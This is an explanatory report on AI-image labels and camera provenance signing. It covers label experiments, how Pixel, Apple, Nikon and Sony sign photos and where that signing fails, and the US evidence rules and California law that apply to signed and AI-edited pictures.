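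Participants rated "AI-generated" as better than "False" at explaining how the content was made. But on average they found every label at least somewhat helpful for judging whether the content was true, even labels that weren't about truth. Viewers seem to distinguish how content was made from whether it is true, but still use the first as evidence for the second.

It is often reasonable to believe a post less after seeing an AI label. If a photo is the only evidence that an event took place, learning that a model generated it leaves no evidence. Wittenberg and colleagues showed participants only misleading images, so any label that reduced belief moved people closer to the truth. Their experiments can't show whether labels would have made viewers equally suspicious of an honest post.

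A German experiment found an even smaller difference between the wordings. In *Implied Authenticity Effect?*, Pawelczyk, Dimmery and Yan showed 877 Instagram users 12 posts, six with AI-generated or AI-altered images and six with real news photos. Participants rated whether the event in each picture had taken place. The label "AI-generated" lowered the rating by 0.27 standard deviations and "Misleading" by 0.28. But the smaller text under "Misleading" also mentioned AI, so both groups learned that AI was involved. The result suggests that a warning adds little once viewers know this, but it doesn't suggest that the two labels mean the same to them.

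Labels change what people believe more than what they intend to do. In both experiments by Wittenberg and colleagues, the plain "AI-generated" label had no significant effect on whether people said they would share the post. *AI labeling reduces the perceived accuracy of online content* (Wang, Sturgis and de Kadt, 2025) also found that labels had limited effects beyond perceived accuracy. People share pictures because they are funny or outrageous, and a label doesn't necessarily change that.

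### When the labelled post is true

To find out whether labels make people more accurate or just more suspicious, researchers need to show them both true posts with AI images and false posts with real photos. Höltervennhoff, Ricker and colleagues did this in April 2025 for *That's another doom I haven't thought about* (2026). They showed 24 posts to 1,354 people, about half in the US and half in the EU, and asked whether each claim was true.

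The posts covered all four combinations of true or false claims with AI-generated or human-made images. For example, one true post used an AI image to illustrate the news that Lady Gaga would appear in the series *Wednesday*. A control group saw no labels. A second group saw "AI-Generated" in the corner of every AI image. In the last group, a third of the images had the wrong label or were missing one they should have had.

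| Picture and claim | Change in correct answers when the feed had labels |
|---|---|
| AI image, false claim | About 3 percentage points more |
| AI image, true claim | About 5 points fewer |
| Human-made image, false claim | About 3 points fewer |
| Human-made image, true claim | No clear change |

The first figure comes from the percentages that Höltervennhoff and colleagues report (82.1% correct without a label and 84.9% with one). The next two are estimates for a typical participant and post, calculated from the odds ratios in their statistical model.

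Labels improved judgements of the posts they were meant for but worsened judgements of two of the other three kinds. Overall, participants became very slightly worse at telling true claims from false ones. Höltervennhoff and colleagues conclude that people used the label as a shortcut, taking its presence to mean the claim was false and its absence to mean it was true. This fails for the Lady Gaga post because whether an actor has joined a series doesn't depend on how somebody illustrated the news.

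*The Unintended Consequences of Labeling AI-Generated Media Online* reports a similar drawback from two experiments on political news posts, with 11,044 respondents in total. Labels lowered belief in the posts and willingness to share them, even when the claims were true.

*It Works When It Works* reports a different result from two experiments on political images. Its labels convinced people that humans had played less part in making a picture, even when the label was wrong, but didn't change how true people thought the picture was. A likely reason for the difference is that the studies asked different questions. Wittenberg, Höltervennhoff and their colleagues asked about a specific claim in a caption, and a viewer who doubts the picture can easily doubt the claim too. This is less likely to affect answers to a question about the image itself. The choice of images may also matter, since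 a viewer who already thinks a picture looks fake learns little from a label.

Studies of text give even more varied results. Gallegos, Shani and colleagues (2026) surveyed 1,601 Americans and reached the conclusion in their title, *Labeling messages as AI-generated does not reduce their persuasive effects*. In *Visible sources and invisible risks*, Lin and Zhang tested AI disclosure on science texts with 433 people. According to The Debrief, the disclosure made misinformation more credible and correct information less so. We can probably learn little about photos from these results, because an argument can be sound whoever wrote it, but a photo is evidence of an event only if a camera was there.

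The effects may also fade outside a survey. In *AI Images, Labels and News Demand*, Adena, Alabrese and colleagues (2025) gave 2,870 British adults the same news article with either a news agency's photo or a matching AI image. Some of the photos were credited and some of the AI images were labelled. Average demand for the outlet's newsletter hardly changed, and participants were poor at recalling the picture's source.

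### Small edits to real photos

Most of these experiments used wholly generated images. The wording closest to Google's "Edited with AI tools" was the "edited or digitally altered" banner in the second experiment by Wittenberg and colleagues. That banner lowered belief by an average of 0.12 standard deviations, but it appeared only on wholly generated images, so the experiment didn't test how people would react to the same words on a real street photo with one passer-by erased.

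The two composites Feng and colleagues used were edited pictures, but both were deceptive. Pawelczyk and colleagues mixed altered pictures with generated ones and did not report results for each kind separately.

*Unspectacular Feed*, the November 2026 study of credit histories, comes closer to the street photo. Its 15 viewers looked at nine posts, three each with wholly generated, AI-enhanced and original images, then rated the credibility of an example of each kind from 1 to 5. The original image averaged 4.27, the partly AI one 2.33 and the wholly AI one 1.53. The drop from the original was about 70% as large for the partly AI image as for the wholly AI one. The sample was small, and because each kind was represented by a different picture, the content of the pictures may explain much of the difference.

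Ratings of individual posts varied more. A picture of a gravesite, whose creator had disclosed the AI enhancement, scored 3.47 out of 5 for authenticity, while a picture of a world leader, also with a disclosure, scored 1.73. In 26 of 135 ratings, a viewer was comfortable with the disclosure but still distrusted the picture. One viewer trusted the gravesite post less because the editing seemed "inauthentic and unnecessary". Another had not known that AI could alter details in a real image. Someone who doesn't know this could easily take "edited with AI" to mean "made by AI".

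Creators expect this misunderstanding. In an earlier stage of the same research, one creator described using generative fill to fit pictures to a magazine layout. The creator did not disclose these edits, partly because viewers might assume the whole post came from AI and scroll past.

Creators also disagree about how to describe an edit. When 15 of them disclosed the same gravesite enhancement, six called it colour recalibration, three called it visual enhancement and one called it object removal. Two chose "audio cleanup", although the edit was to a still image. Software that records which tool the owner used at least avoids such mistakes.

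Viewers disagree about which edits deserve a label. Höltervennhoff and colleagues held focus groups with 18 people from the US and EU. A few thought minor AI edits, such as filters, needed no label. Others wanted a label on every AI edit, because even a subtle edit can change what a picture means. Some suggested separate labels for enhanced and edited images, though one participant wondered whether that would make the system too complicated.

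More detailed labels might help viewers tell repaired details from invented ones. *Examining the Impact of Label Detail and Content Stakes on User Perceptions* (2025) suggests that platforms can add detail to labels on AI images without reducing engagement. It also found that people trusted images more when the stakes were low, so a label that seems harmless on a holiday photo could have a different effect on a photo of an arrest.

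The missing experiment is simple to design. Researchers could show people the same real photo, either before or after someone was erased from it, with no label, the label "Edited with AI tools", or a notice that the owner had removed a person. They could then ask how many people were in the street, which the edit affects, and whether the street was wet, which it doesn't. A good label would make viewers doubt only their answer about the number of people.

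### Pictures without a label

The implied truth effect first appeared in experiments on news headlines. Pennycook and colleagues (2020) added fact-checkers' warnings to some of the headlines. According to the review by Pawelczyk and colleagues, the warnings lowered belief in those headlines by 0.032 on a scale from 0 to 1 and raised belief in the others by 0.011. In a second experiment with larger warnings, both effects grew, and the rise was still about a third the size of the fall.

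Fact-checkers may have approved a headline that has no warning, or they may never have seen it. Some readers assume it was approved. Pennycook and colleagues also added "Verified" labels to some headlines. This counteracted the effect, probably because readers could now see what an approved headline looked like and stopped assuming that every unmarked one had been approved.

Viewers have some reason to trust unlabelled pictures more when a platform labels fakes. Suppose 20 of every 100 pictures are fake. If the platform labels 18 of them, then 2 of the 82 unlabelled pictures are fake, or about 2%. If it labels only 3, then 17 of the 97 unlabelled pictures are fake, or almost 18%, and viewers have hardly any more reason to trust them than if there were no labels. Platforms can be close to the second case, as Instagram was in Indicator's March 2026 audit.

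Pawelczyk and colleagues tested the effect with images by labelling only three of the six AI pictures in each feed that had labels. Participants who saw labels rated unlabelled pictures 0.019 higher on a scale from 0 to 1. An "AI-generated" label lowered the rating of a labelled picture by 0.091, about five times as much. If both figures applied everywhere, labels would lower average belief in AI pictures only where a platform labelled more than about 17% of them. The true threshold is probably lower, since rare labels should give viewers less reason to trust unlabelled pictures.

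Much of the extra trust may also have gone to real photos, where it was justified. The rating of real news photos rose by 0.024, while that of unlabelled AI pictures rose by 0.011, an increase too small to distinguish from chance. Pawelczyk and colleagues caution that their sample was too small to settle whether the two increases differ.

This may explain an apparent conflict with *It Works When It Works*, which found almost no overall effect. That study measured whether people thought unlabelled AI images came from humans, and Pawelczyk and colleagues also found no clear effect for AI images alone. *The Unintended Consequences of Labeling AI-Generated Media Online*, however, found that partial labelling made unlabelled content seem more authentic.

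*It Works When It Works* attributes its near-zero result to two opposing reactions. Labels on some images implied that the others were authentic, but they also reminded people that fakes were around and made them more sceptical. Participants showed such scepticism in the survey by Höltervennhoff and colleagues, where 67% of the group with perfectly accurate labels reported noticing AI images without a label, although there were none. The question may have prompted some of those answers.

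More harmfully, participants in the same survey more often believed false claims illustrated with human-made images when there were labels in the feed. Even if AI detection were perfect, a real photo from one war with a caption about another would have no AI label, and some viewers would take the missing label as support for the caption.

People relied on labels even when the labels were unreliable. Participants in the group where a third of the labels were wrong judged false posts with AI images less accurately than those who saw correct labels. This matters for phones that record only AI edits, because people can remove the record. None of these experiments tested a lightly edited photo that had lost its record.

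The evidence from images supports a small implied truth effect, meaning that labelling some images makes people slightly more likely to believe unlabelled ones. The evidence is stronger for real photos than for AI images, so it only weakly supports the common fear that labels make people believe unlabelled fakes.

### "Captured with a camera"

No controlled experiment seems to have tested the words "captured with a camera" on photos. The nearest substitute is the normal records in the study by Feng and colleagues. When every item in a feed had a normal record, trust in items with true claims rose by 0.05 points, which was not statistically significant. People whose feeds also contained incomplete or invalid records trusted the items with normal records 0.08 points more than people whose feeds had only normal records did.

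A positive label therefore seems to be persuasive partly because other photos lack it. If so, "captured with a camera" could become less persuasive as more photos carry the label, much as the browser padlock became less informative once most websites were encrypted.

Other results are suggestive at best. The original image in *Unspectacular Feed* scored 4.27 for credibility, but the feed was designed to show the notice "No AI involvement detected" on such posts, so we can't tell how much of the score came from the notice and how much from the picture. In the experiment by Adena and colleagues, a photo credit did little to raise demand for the newsletter, though a credit is a weaker assurance than a signed record.

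There is a good case for raising trust in genuine photos. Participants in the survey by Höltervennhoff and colleagues were more inclined to reject true claims than to accept false ones, and a review they cite, covering 67 papers, found the same tendency. A label that reassures people about real photos addresses this problem, whereas an AI warning may make it worse. Höltervennhoff and colleagues recommend exploring ways to certify authentic information and mention YouTube's "Captured with a camera" notice as a good example.

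But viewers may extend that trust too far. The media that Feng and colleagues used included a genuine photo of a meteor that appeared to be falling into a volcano but had probably landed about 10 kilometres away. After people saw the records, their trust in unedited lifestyle pictures and videos rose by 0.22 points and their agreement with the claims about them by 0.21. Yet on average their judgements came no closer to the truth, which can happen only if belief in a false claim rose along with belief in a true one. The record apparently made a misleading post more convincing because the picture in it was real.

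A valid record also justifies less trust than the label suggests. According to *Verifying Provenance of Digital Media*, the only security claims in C2PA's specifications are that checking software can detect tampering with the credential and changes to certain parts of the file. Other changes, including changes to metadata outside the credential, may go undetected. A viewer could therefore see a valid capture record beside a date or location that somebody had altered. The paper adds that some promotional material and public statements by C2PA's advocates have overstated what the technology provides.

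Viewers also can't tell from the label how well the signing device protects its key. In February 2026 *Media Integrity and Authentication* noted that there was still no guidance on how a certificate's security level should affect what viewers see. It warned of misplaced trust and recommended that, for records made on offline devices, checking tools show only results from the most reliable methods. Without guidance on security levels, an app could show the same "captured with a camera" label for a phone with a dedicated security chip and for a device whose key is much easier to extract.

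## How much does a signed photo prove to a newsroom or a court?

A picture editor or a judge can examine the record behind the label. A valid signature shows only that the parts of the file covered by the hash have not changed since a particular device or app signed them. *Verifying Provenance of Digital Media* states that C2PA "was not designed to determine authenticity". It argues that a provenance system should also guarantee that the camera and the checker agree on the time, and that the checker can detect a change to any bit of the file.

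After confirming that a file is unchanged, a newsroom or court needs several more steps to establish that the event was real. The table uses the example of a signed photo of a police officer striking a man, posted with the caption "Tuesday's protest".

| What the editor wants to conclude | What could be wrong despite a valid signature |
|---|---|
| The camera's sensor recorded this picture | Somebody compromised the device or app, and it signed a picture from elsewhere |
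| The camera was pointed at the street | It was pointed at a screen or a print |
| The officer really struck the man | Two actors staged the scene |
| It happened at Tuesday's protest | The caption is false, and it sits outside the signed file |
| The officer struck first | The photo is genuine but leaves out the previous ten seconds |

Better engineering can help only with the first two rows and the date in the fourth. Sony says its Camera Verify service does not verify whether a photo shows what it is claimed to show. iClarified's *Apple Reference Image Creates a Verifiable 'Digital Negative'* (2026) makes the same point about Apple's system, which can reveal later edits but not a staged scene.

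### Where the device signs

An attacker has fewer chances to swap the picture before it is signed if the device signs it closer to the sensor. But raw sensor values are not yet a viewable picture, so designers have to choose between signing early and signing something viewable.

On the Pixel 10, the Pixel Camera app signs the finished JPEG only after the phone's software has processed the sensor data. It uses a key held in the phone's security chip. Google's servers check whether the phone and app are genuine, whether the phone started up in an approved version of Android, how recently it received security patches, and whether the chip created the key.

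These checks make the key hard to steal or misuse, but the chip cannot verify that the picture it helps to sign came from the sensor. Lynch and Hanna acknowledge that the security of any claim depends on the app and operating system being uncompromised and having the latest security patches. They say Google is working with C2PA on future security levels that would extend protection deeper into the hardware.

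Apple signs early, then signs again at the end. *The Provenance-Privacy Paradox* (2026), an analysis of Apple's design, explains that each sensor generates its own key pair during manufacturing. Apple also certifies which sensor belongs with which phone's Secure Enclave, a separate processor that guards keys. At capture the phone makes two linked signatures:

- Sensor signature = Sign(sensor's key; raw pixels + digest of the time and device data)
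- Phone signature = Sign(Secure Enclave's key; hash of the sensor signature + camera metadata)

The second signature covers a hash of the first, so nobody can attach one photo's focal length to another's pixels without detection. Before signing the developed picture, Apple's servers also check the pairing of sensor and phone, check for revocations, and score how closely the data resembles real sensor output.

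*Signing Right Away* (2025) proposes keeping all of this on the device. An authenticated sensor sends encrypted data to a protected part of the processor, where certified firmware processes and signs the picture. The result is an ordinary Content Credential with extra evidence about the route the data took.

| | Pixel 10 | Apple Reference Image | *Signing Right Away* |
|---|---|---|---|
| **First signature** | After processing | Before processing | After processing |
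| **What makes the viewable picture** | The phone's camera software | Apple's servers | A protected part of the device's processor |
| **What a newsroom has to trust** | The security chip, Android, Pixel Camera and Google's certificate servers | The sensor, the Secure Enclave, Apple's factory records, and its servers and final signing key | The sensor, the encrypted link, the protected firmware and the manufacturer's certificates |

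### Apple's criticism of C2PA

Apple argues that C2PA systems attach their records too late. An attacker could inject false pixels between the sensor and the processor, or take over the operating system and change the image before the phone signs it. It adds that a compromise at any later editing step would also undermine the record, and that viewers could not detect it.

This criticism fits the Pixel 10 fairly well, since Google itself says the record depends on the operating system. It applies less to C2PA as a format, because a device built to the *Signing Right Away* design would protect the picture from the sensor onward and still produce a C2PA record.

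Apple's other two complaints apply less to the Pixel. Apple objects to timestamps from a device's general operating system, but the Pixel has its own protected clock. Apple also objects to records that tie photos to an identifiable person or device, but the Pixel uses a new key for each photo.

Apple offers a stronger guarantee of when a photo was taken, because its two time tokens establish the earliest and latest times it could have been taken without relying on the phone's clock. An investigator can therefore rule out a photo from last year's war, unless somebody photographed an old picture on a screen.

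### Criticism of Apple

Apple asks people to trust it at nearly every step, since it certifies the sensors, issues the time tokens, runs the servers and signs the final picture. Anyone can inspect Apple's processing settings, which reduces the need for trust in the development stage. But every reference image carries the same Apple signature, so a serious flaw in the final signing system could cast doubt on all of them.

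The server's score for sensor data is harder to inspect. Gregory reports that it comes from an AI model that Apple keeps private. He considers the secrecy defensible because publishing the model would help forgers, but he points out that the score is a probability, while the rest of the check is yes-or-no. An expert witness could explain the signatures step by step but could say much less about why the model gave a particular photo a low score.

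InfoQ's *Apple Reference Image Signs Photos at the Sensor* (2026) reports other doubts from developers on the discussion sites Hacker News and Reddit. They asked what the signature proves if somebody photographs a screen, and noted that the promise of anonymity depends on Apple's cloud.

A newsroom may also have trouble viewing the evidence. Gregory writes that Apple has promised to support other companies' viewers. Until then, an editor will need an Apple device to switch between the edited photo and the reference image. A photographer who expects a dispute should save the digital negative before the phone erases it, because a court's expert may want the raw data as well as Apple's developed version.

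### When a camera signed the wrong picture

Nikon added C2PA signing to its Z6 III camera in firmware released on 27 August 2025. Eight days later, Nikon confirmed a fault in which the camera had signed an image it had not captured, according to the company's notice in Nikon Rumors' *Nikon sent out a new notice informing users*. Nikon suspended the service, then announced that it would revoke every C2PA certificate it had issued, according to Digital Camera World's *Nikon revokes all C2PA image authenticity certificates after major vulnerability exposed*. It is unclear whether Nikon has resumed the service.

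In August 2026 a security researcher demonstrated that a compromised Android phone could sign images that no camera had taken. The signature was mathematically sound, but the phone applied it to images it should have rejected, so a strong key does not compensate for weak software around it.

Android Authority's failed attempts to fake a Pixel 10 record suggest that forgery still takes more than ordinary editing skills. Most people who want to mislead will find it easier to post a picture without a record.

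A newsroom should not judge a sensational photo by how rare forged signatures are overall. Even if only one signed photo in a million is forged, the rate could be far higher among photos of, say, a massacre or a candidate taking a bribe, because someone who goes to the trouble of compromising a phone will probably use it to send editors fake pictures of newsworthy events.

### Withdrawing trust after a failure

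When an issuer revokes a certificate, it publishes a notice that people should stop trusting the certificate even though it hasn't expired. This works only if the checking program looks for the notice. heise online's *Photo news* reports that after Nikon's failure, other checking sites still accepted the falsified images. A newsroom that saved a result from before the revocation would also have an outdated answer unless it checked the photo again.

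Revocation can hurt honest photographers too. Nikon had to revoke its old certificates as well as fix the camera, because pictures that people had already forged would otherwise have continued to pass. But revoking all the certificates also removed the support for genuine photos, so a photographer who took an important picture during those eight days could no longer rely on its signature.

Google issues a separate certificate for each photo, so it could revoke the certificate of one forged picture without affecting any other photo. But if nobody can link two photos from the same Pixel, finding one forgery won't help identify what else the compromised phone signed.

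Gregory explains that Apple can revoke every photo from a sensor if a series of them drifts too far from what the hardware should produce. Apple says it can do this without exposing the photographer's identity. Revoking by sensor catches more forgeries than revoking one photo at a time, but if the private model misjudges an unusual or damaged sensor, an honest owner could lose a whole archive of evidence.

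### Photographs of screens

A forger can get a fake picture signed without attacking the phone by displaying it on a good screen and photographing it. The sensor records actual light from the screen, so the signature is valid and there is no compromised key to revoke.

Sony's check for a three-dimensional subject is meant to catch photos taken of other pictures. In the photo of the police officer, the officer should be nearer to the camera than the buildings in the background. If everything lies on one flat surface, the camera was probably pointed at a picture.

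The check tests only whether the subject is flat. A genuine photo of a contract, a mural or a television broadcast would fail, so a failed check does not establish deception. A scene staged by two actors in a real street would pass. For a news photo of a crowd, though, a flat result would be a strong reason to investigate.

Gregory says that Apple's published design does not specify whether its fraud analysis looks for photographed screens, and that specialist capture apps have included such a defence for some time. An investigator who receives a reference image therefore cannot assume that Apple has ruled out a photographed screen.

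### Weaknesses in current cryptography

On 5 December 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI announced that their unreleased AI models had found mathematical weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet. In their joint statement, the companies did not name the algorithms. They said the weaknesses posed no immediate threat to the public and did not affect the newer US post-quantum standards.

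Photo signatures use some of the same general kinds of cryptography as the internet, but nobody can infer from the statement that these signatures are affected. Apple's sensor signs with ECDSA P-256, a widely used elliptic-curve method, and neither company has said whether its findings concern that method.

If someone broke a signing method, attackers could work out private keys from public ones and sign fakes without touching a phone, so even a perfect security chip would not stop them. Old photos could keep some of their value if a trusted authority had timestamped their signatures before the break, using a method that remained secure.

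Gregory reports that Apple built the final signature in its two-stage process to stay secure for decades. If someone broke the sensor's signature method, a reference image developed before the break would still have that final signature, but an undeveloped negative would depend on the sensor's signature when its owner sent it to Apple. People holding important negatives therefore have a reason to develop them early.

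### Newsrooms mostly sign their own work

News organisations can use Content Credentials to check pictures they receive or to show readers where published pictures came from. Progress has been more visible on the second use.

In July 2026, Ukraine's public broadcaster, Suspilne, announced a test version of a system for signing its own content, starting with photos on its website. Readers can open a "cr" mark to see who published a picture and what changes were made to it. Suspilne plans to add audio and video later. Its certificates identify the broadcaster as the publisher and protect the file's history.

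The project still has few cameras that can sign photos. CEETV's *BBC* (2026) reports that BBC Media Action, the BBC's international charity, paid for two professional cameras with C2PA support. A photo from one of them can have a signed history from capture to publication on the website. For anything shot on another camera, Suspilne's signature shows that Suspilne published it, but readers still have to trust its journalists about where it came from.

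One of Suspilne's producers says people can now quickly distinguish its original content from synthetic content. That is true in the limited sense that readers can check a fake Suspilne report for the broadcaster's signature and notice that it is missing. But a signature doesn't prove that a picture is real, because the newsroom's own staff may have been fooled by it before signing it.

Suspilne's choice reflects a wider change in the purpose of C2PA. 小寺 (2026), in *ウクライナで拡散するAI偽情報*, a Japanese report on an October summit in Tokyo, explains that people first expected C2PA to help expose fakes. As AI pictures became harder to recognise, the task became signing genuine material.

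Broadcasters are further along with photos than with video. According to the same report, more of the photos that reach them now carry C2PA records, which are starting to be useful. For video, Adobe Premiere supports the standard, but specialist news-editing programs do not. The report recommends that newsrooms sign at capture, use the organisation's identity, check which information their publishing system keeps, demand C2PA support from suppliers and measure how many records survive.

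Some organisations are extending the record to video. *Sony, Reuters partner on 'world-first' near-live workflow integrating C2PA metadata and TAMS* (Priestley, 2026) describes a system from Sony and the Reuters news agency that aims to preserve the record as video is edited, packaged and distributed. France Télévisions has signed its midday and evening news bulletins every day since September 2025, according to IPTC. A signed bulletin protects the broadcaster against impostors, but it reveals little about where each clip came from.

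The European Broadcasting Union, an alliance of public broadcasters, also announced that its news-sharing platform had begun showing journalists verifiable information about where incoming images came from (EBU, 2024). This suits editors because they receive the picture from a partner organisation, before a social network can delete that information.

### What fact-checkers gain

The best figures on time saved come from a Japanese government programme. *情報の真正性を可視化するC2PA技術を活用した偽・誤情報対策の開発・実証* (2026) describes tools that NTT Docomo Business built to check a picture's metadata at capture, sign the picture in C2PA format and help fact-checkers use the result. The company tested the tools with fact-checking organisations.

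| Scenario | False or misleading information detected | Reduction in fact-checking work |
|---|---|---|
| Election | 96.5% | 73.8% |
| Disaster | 86.4% | 31.1% |

At those rates, ten hours of work would fall to about two and a half in the election scenario and about seven in the disaster scenario. Both reductions exceed the company's target of at least 15%. The large gap between them suggests that the benefit depends heavily on the story.

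These results are promising, but they come from the developer's own trial of tools designed around signed material. They do not show how much time a fact-checker would save on a normal day, when most pictures from strangers have passed through a platform and lost their records. The detection rate also does not measure how often the tools wrongly cast doubt on true material.

Journalists can disagree about what happened even when footage is genuine. *When seeing is no longer believing* (Abu-Fadel, 2026), an AI-assisted summary of interviews by the *Columbia Journalism Review*, gives the example of the October 2023 explosion at Al-Ahli Arab Hospital in Gaza, where news organisations examined the same bystander footage and reached conflicting conclusions. A valid signature would have settled whether anyone had altered the footage, but that was not the main dispute.

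A signature would help more with what the verification specialist Henk van Ess calls "hybrid AI" images, which are almost entirely real but have one altered detail, such as the badge on a soldier's uniform. Comparing the street and the weather with other pictures may not reveal the change, because those parts are genuine. Comparing the image with an original that has a valid capture record could reveal the altered badge at once.

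Investigators usually test a picture against other pictures and records. Alison Killing of the *Financial Times* said in the same interviews that much less open-source footage has come out of Iran and Gaza than out of Syria and Ukraine. When there are fewer independent pictures to compare, a picture with a reliable history is more useful.

Wu and colleagues add that AI has made comparing pictures less reliable. A generator can place the same person in a series of invented scenes, so several pictures may agree only because they came from the same source material. They recommend that anyone making an important decision authenticate the source record and confirm the event through an independent channel.

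An investigator cannot always tell from signatures whether two photos come from independent sources. Google and Apple both designed their systems so that outsiders cannot link two photos from the same phone. Ten validly signed photos of a shooting could come from ten witnesses or from one compromised phone, and the records would look much the same in either case, so the investigator still has to find the people who took the photos.

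### Human-rights investigators wanted this first

Human-rights groups built capture tools long before C2PA existed. Gregory recalls that about fifteen years ago, people dismissed real footage from places such as Syria as fake. His organisation, WITNESS, and the Guardian Project, a group that develops secure software, responded with the tool now called ProofMode. By 2014 WITNESS was arguing that every camera should have a similar mode.

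The liar's dividend is the advantage a person gains by dismissing a genuine photo as fake, which is plausible because people know that fakes are common. A capture record helps even if forgery remains possible. The person denying the photo can no longer just call it AI-generated. They have to suggest that somebody compromised the phone, photographed a screen or staged the scene, and investigators can look for evidence of each.

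An organisation that uses a specialist app can train its contributors and keep their original files, but a phone's default is already running when an untrained bystander sees a crime. Gregory welcomes Apple's decision not to rely on location data, which can be inaccurate and can endanger the photographer. But an investigator who receives a reference image will have to work out where it was taken some other way, for example by matching buildings with satellite pictures.

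### What US evidence rules require

US federal courts have no special rule for signed photos. Under Federal Rule of Evidence 901, the side that offers a photo needs enough evidence for a reasonable jury to find that the photo is what that side claims. A witness who saw the scene can usually provide this by testifying that the photo shows it accurately. The jury then decides how much weight to give the photo.

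A photo therefore does not need a Content Credential to become evidence. The credential is more useful when no witness can describe the scene, such as when investigators find the photo on a dead person's phone. Rule 901 lets a party authenticate an item by describing the process that produced it and showing that the process gives accurate results. An expert could explain how the phone signs photos, confirm that the signature is valid and describe how someone might defeat the system.

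Two rules that took effect in December 2017 can spare the expert a trip to court:

- **Rule 902(13)** covers a record that an electronic process generated. A report from C2PA checking software might qualify.
- **Rule 902(14)** covers data that somebody copied from a device or file and confirmed by "a process of digital identification", such as comparing hashes.

Under either rule, a signature alone is not enough. A qualified person has to certify the process in writing, and the other side must receive notice and a fair chance to challenge it. The hash inside a Content Credential can leave out parts of the file, so it can't fully replace a forensic examiner's hash.

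Hearsay rules, which restrict the use of statements made outside court, matter for the details inside a record. In *United States v. Lizarraga-Tirado* (2015), a federal appeals court held that a location marker and coordinates that Google Earth generated automatically were not hearsay, because no person had made the statement. It added that a marker placed and labelled by hand would raise a hearsay problem.

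By the same reasoning, a capture time the phone recorded automatically should face fewer hearsay objections than a description the photographer typed. Both could be in the same manifest under the same valid signature, so a lawyer would need to separate them. C2PA's distinction between "created" and "gathered" assertions could help.

### Proposed rules on AI evidence

The federal judiciary's advisory committee on evidence rules has considered two changes. The first, a draft Rule 901(c), covers suspected deepfakes. If the opponent offered enough evidence to support a finding that AI had fabricated an item, the side presenting the item would face a harder test than it does now. It would have to persuade the judge that the item was more likely than not authentic.

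Content Credentials could help either side under this draft. A record reading "Edited with AI tools" might help an opponent argue for an inquiry, even though the edit may have only erased a passer-by, not fabricated a street. A valid capture record could help the side offering the photo pass the second stage. In 2025 the committee decided to hold the draft in reserve instead of publishing it for comment.

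It did publish the other proposal, Rule 707, in August 2025. The rule would apply the reliability tests for expert witnesses to certain machine-generated evidence that a party offers without an expert. It probably wouldn't cover an ordinary photo. It is more likely to cover an AI detector's finding that a photo is fake, and a party relying on Apple's private sensor score might face similar questions about reliability.

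Public comment on Rule 707 closed in February 2026. It is unclear what the committee decided afterwards, but under the usual timetable the rule could not take effect before December 2027. For now, judges must handle AI disputes under the existing rules.

### What courts have done so far

No published US decision appears to have relied on a Content Credential. Courts have instead dealt with AI pictures using witnesses, experts and ordinary metadata.

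In *Washington v. Puloka* (2024), a state judge in a murder case excluded a phone video that the defence had enhanced with AI, because forensic video analysts had not accepted the method as reliable. A Content Credential could have documented which program enhanced the video, but it would not have shown the judge whether the added detail was accurate.

A California judge ended the plaintiffs' case in *Mendones v. Cushman & Wakefield* (2025) after finding that they had submitted deepfake video.

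The liar's dividend has also come up in court. In a California lawsuit over a fatal crash, Tesla's lawyers suggested in 2023 that recorded statements by Elon Musk might be deepfakes, but the judge did not accept this as a reason for Musk to avoid questioning. A signed original recording could shorten such an argument if somebody had kept the file.

The closest precedent for signed photos is a 2018 case in the Democratic Republic of Congo, which did not involve C2PA. A military court convicted two militia commanders in a case that included photos taken with eyeWitness to Atrocities, an app set up by the International Bar Association. The app records data about when and where a photo is taken and sends a protected copy to secure storage. The case also relied on other evidence, and investigators had planned from the start for a court to examine the photos.

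## What does the law require of cameras and platforms?

A court can use a capture record only if the camera made one and nobody deleted it. From 1 January 2027, California will require large platforms to show provenance records and stop stripping them, and from 2028 it will require new cameras to embed a record by default. The European Union requires providers of AI tools to mark generated or altered pictures, but it imposes no requirements on cameras that take ordinary photos.

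### California's rule for new cameras

The California AI Transparency Act started as SB 942, a 2024 bill about AI generators. In October 2025, AB 853 delayed the Act until 2 August 2026 and added duties for platforms and camera makers, according to the California Legislature's *California AI Transparency Act*. The governor signed two more amendments, SB 1000 and AB 2713, on 30 September 2026.

The Act defines a capture device as one that can record photos, audio or video, so it covers phones as well as cameras. The manufacturer is whoever produces the device for sale in California, whatever the company's size. The text of SB 1000 excludes companies that only assemble devices (CalMatters, 2026), so Apple would be responsible for an iPhone, but a contractor that only assembled it would not.

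The law firm Mayer Brown (2025) describes two duties. The manufacturer must give users the option to include a "latent disclosure", which is information hidden in the file, and must embed such disclosures by default. The disclosure has to convey:

- the manufacturer's name
- the device's name and version number
- the time and date when the device created or altered the content

Requiring both an option and a default suggests that cameras must record provenance data from the start but let the owner switch this off. The Pixel 10 comes close, although Google describes no off switch. Apple's Reference Image would not be enough by itself because the owner has to turn it on. Samsung's practice of signing only AI edits would not be enough either.

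Those companies might still comply with the 2028 rule without changing much. Cameras and phones already record their make, model and the time in ordinary metadata, and the list above does not include a digital signature. The Act defines digital signatures separately and mentions them in its rules for platforms, so a manufacturer could argue that legislators would have required one here if they had wanted it. But SB 1000's findings stress that consumers should be able to verify where content came from, and unsigned metadata gives them little means of doing so. No court seems to have decided the question.

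Manufacturers also have to comply only where doing so is technically feasible and consistent with widely adopted standards, according to a legislative analysis in the California Legislature's *AB 853*. The maker of a cheap phone might argue that the device has nowhere safe to keep a signing key, but it could hardly claim that the phone can't record the device name and the time.

The duty covers devices "first produced for sale" in California on or after 1 January 2028, according to Counsel Stack's *California § 22757.3.3* (2026), so phones that people already own are exempt. It is less clear whether the date applies to a model or to each unit. If it applies to a model, a Galaxy phone that went on sale in February 2028 might be exempt because Samsung had started producing it in December 2027.

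### California's rule for AI edits

A phone maker that supplies its own generative editing tool probably has a second set of duties, and these already apply. Under the Act, anyone who produces a publicly accessible generative AI system is a "covered provider". Until September, this applied only to systems with more than a million monthly users, but SB 1000 removed that threshold with immediate effect.

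The provider must put a hidden disclosure in any image its system creates or alters, unless the alteration is a "minor modification". The disclosure states the provider's name, the system's version, the time, a unique identifier, and whether the system created or altered the image. The digest of SB 1000 describes the earlier duty as covering content that a system "created", so the amendment makes it much clearer that the law covers tools such as Magic Eraser.

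For still photos, SB 1000 lists the minor modifications as changes to brightness, contrast or colour, sharpening, saturating, resizing, scaling, cropping, format conversion and denoising. The list does not include erasing an object, however small. Its entry for sharpening has no exception for a model that turns a blurred 3 into a crisp 8.

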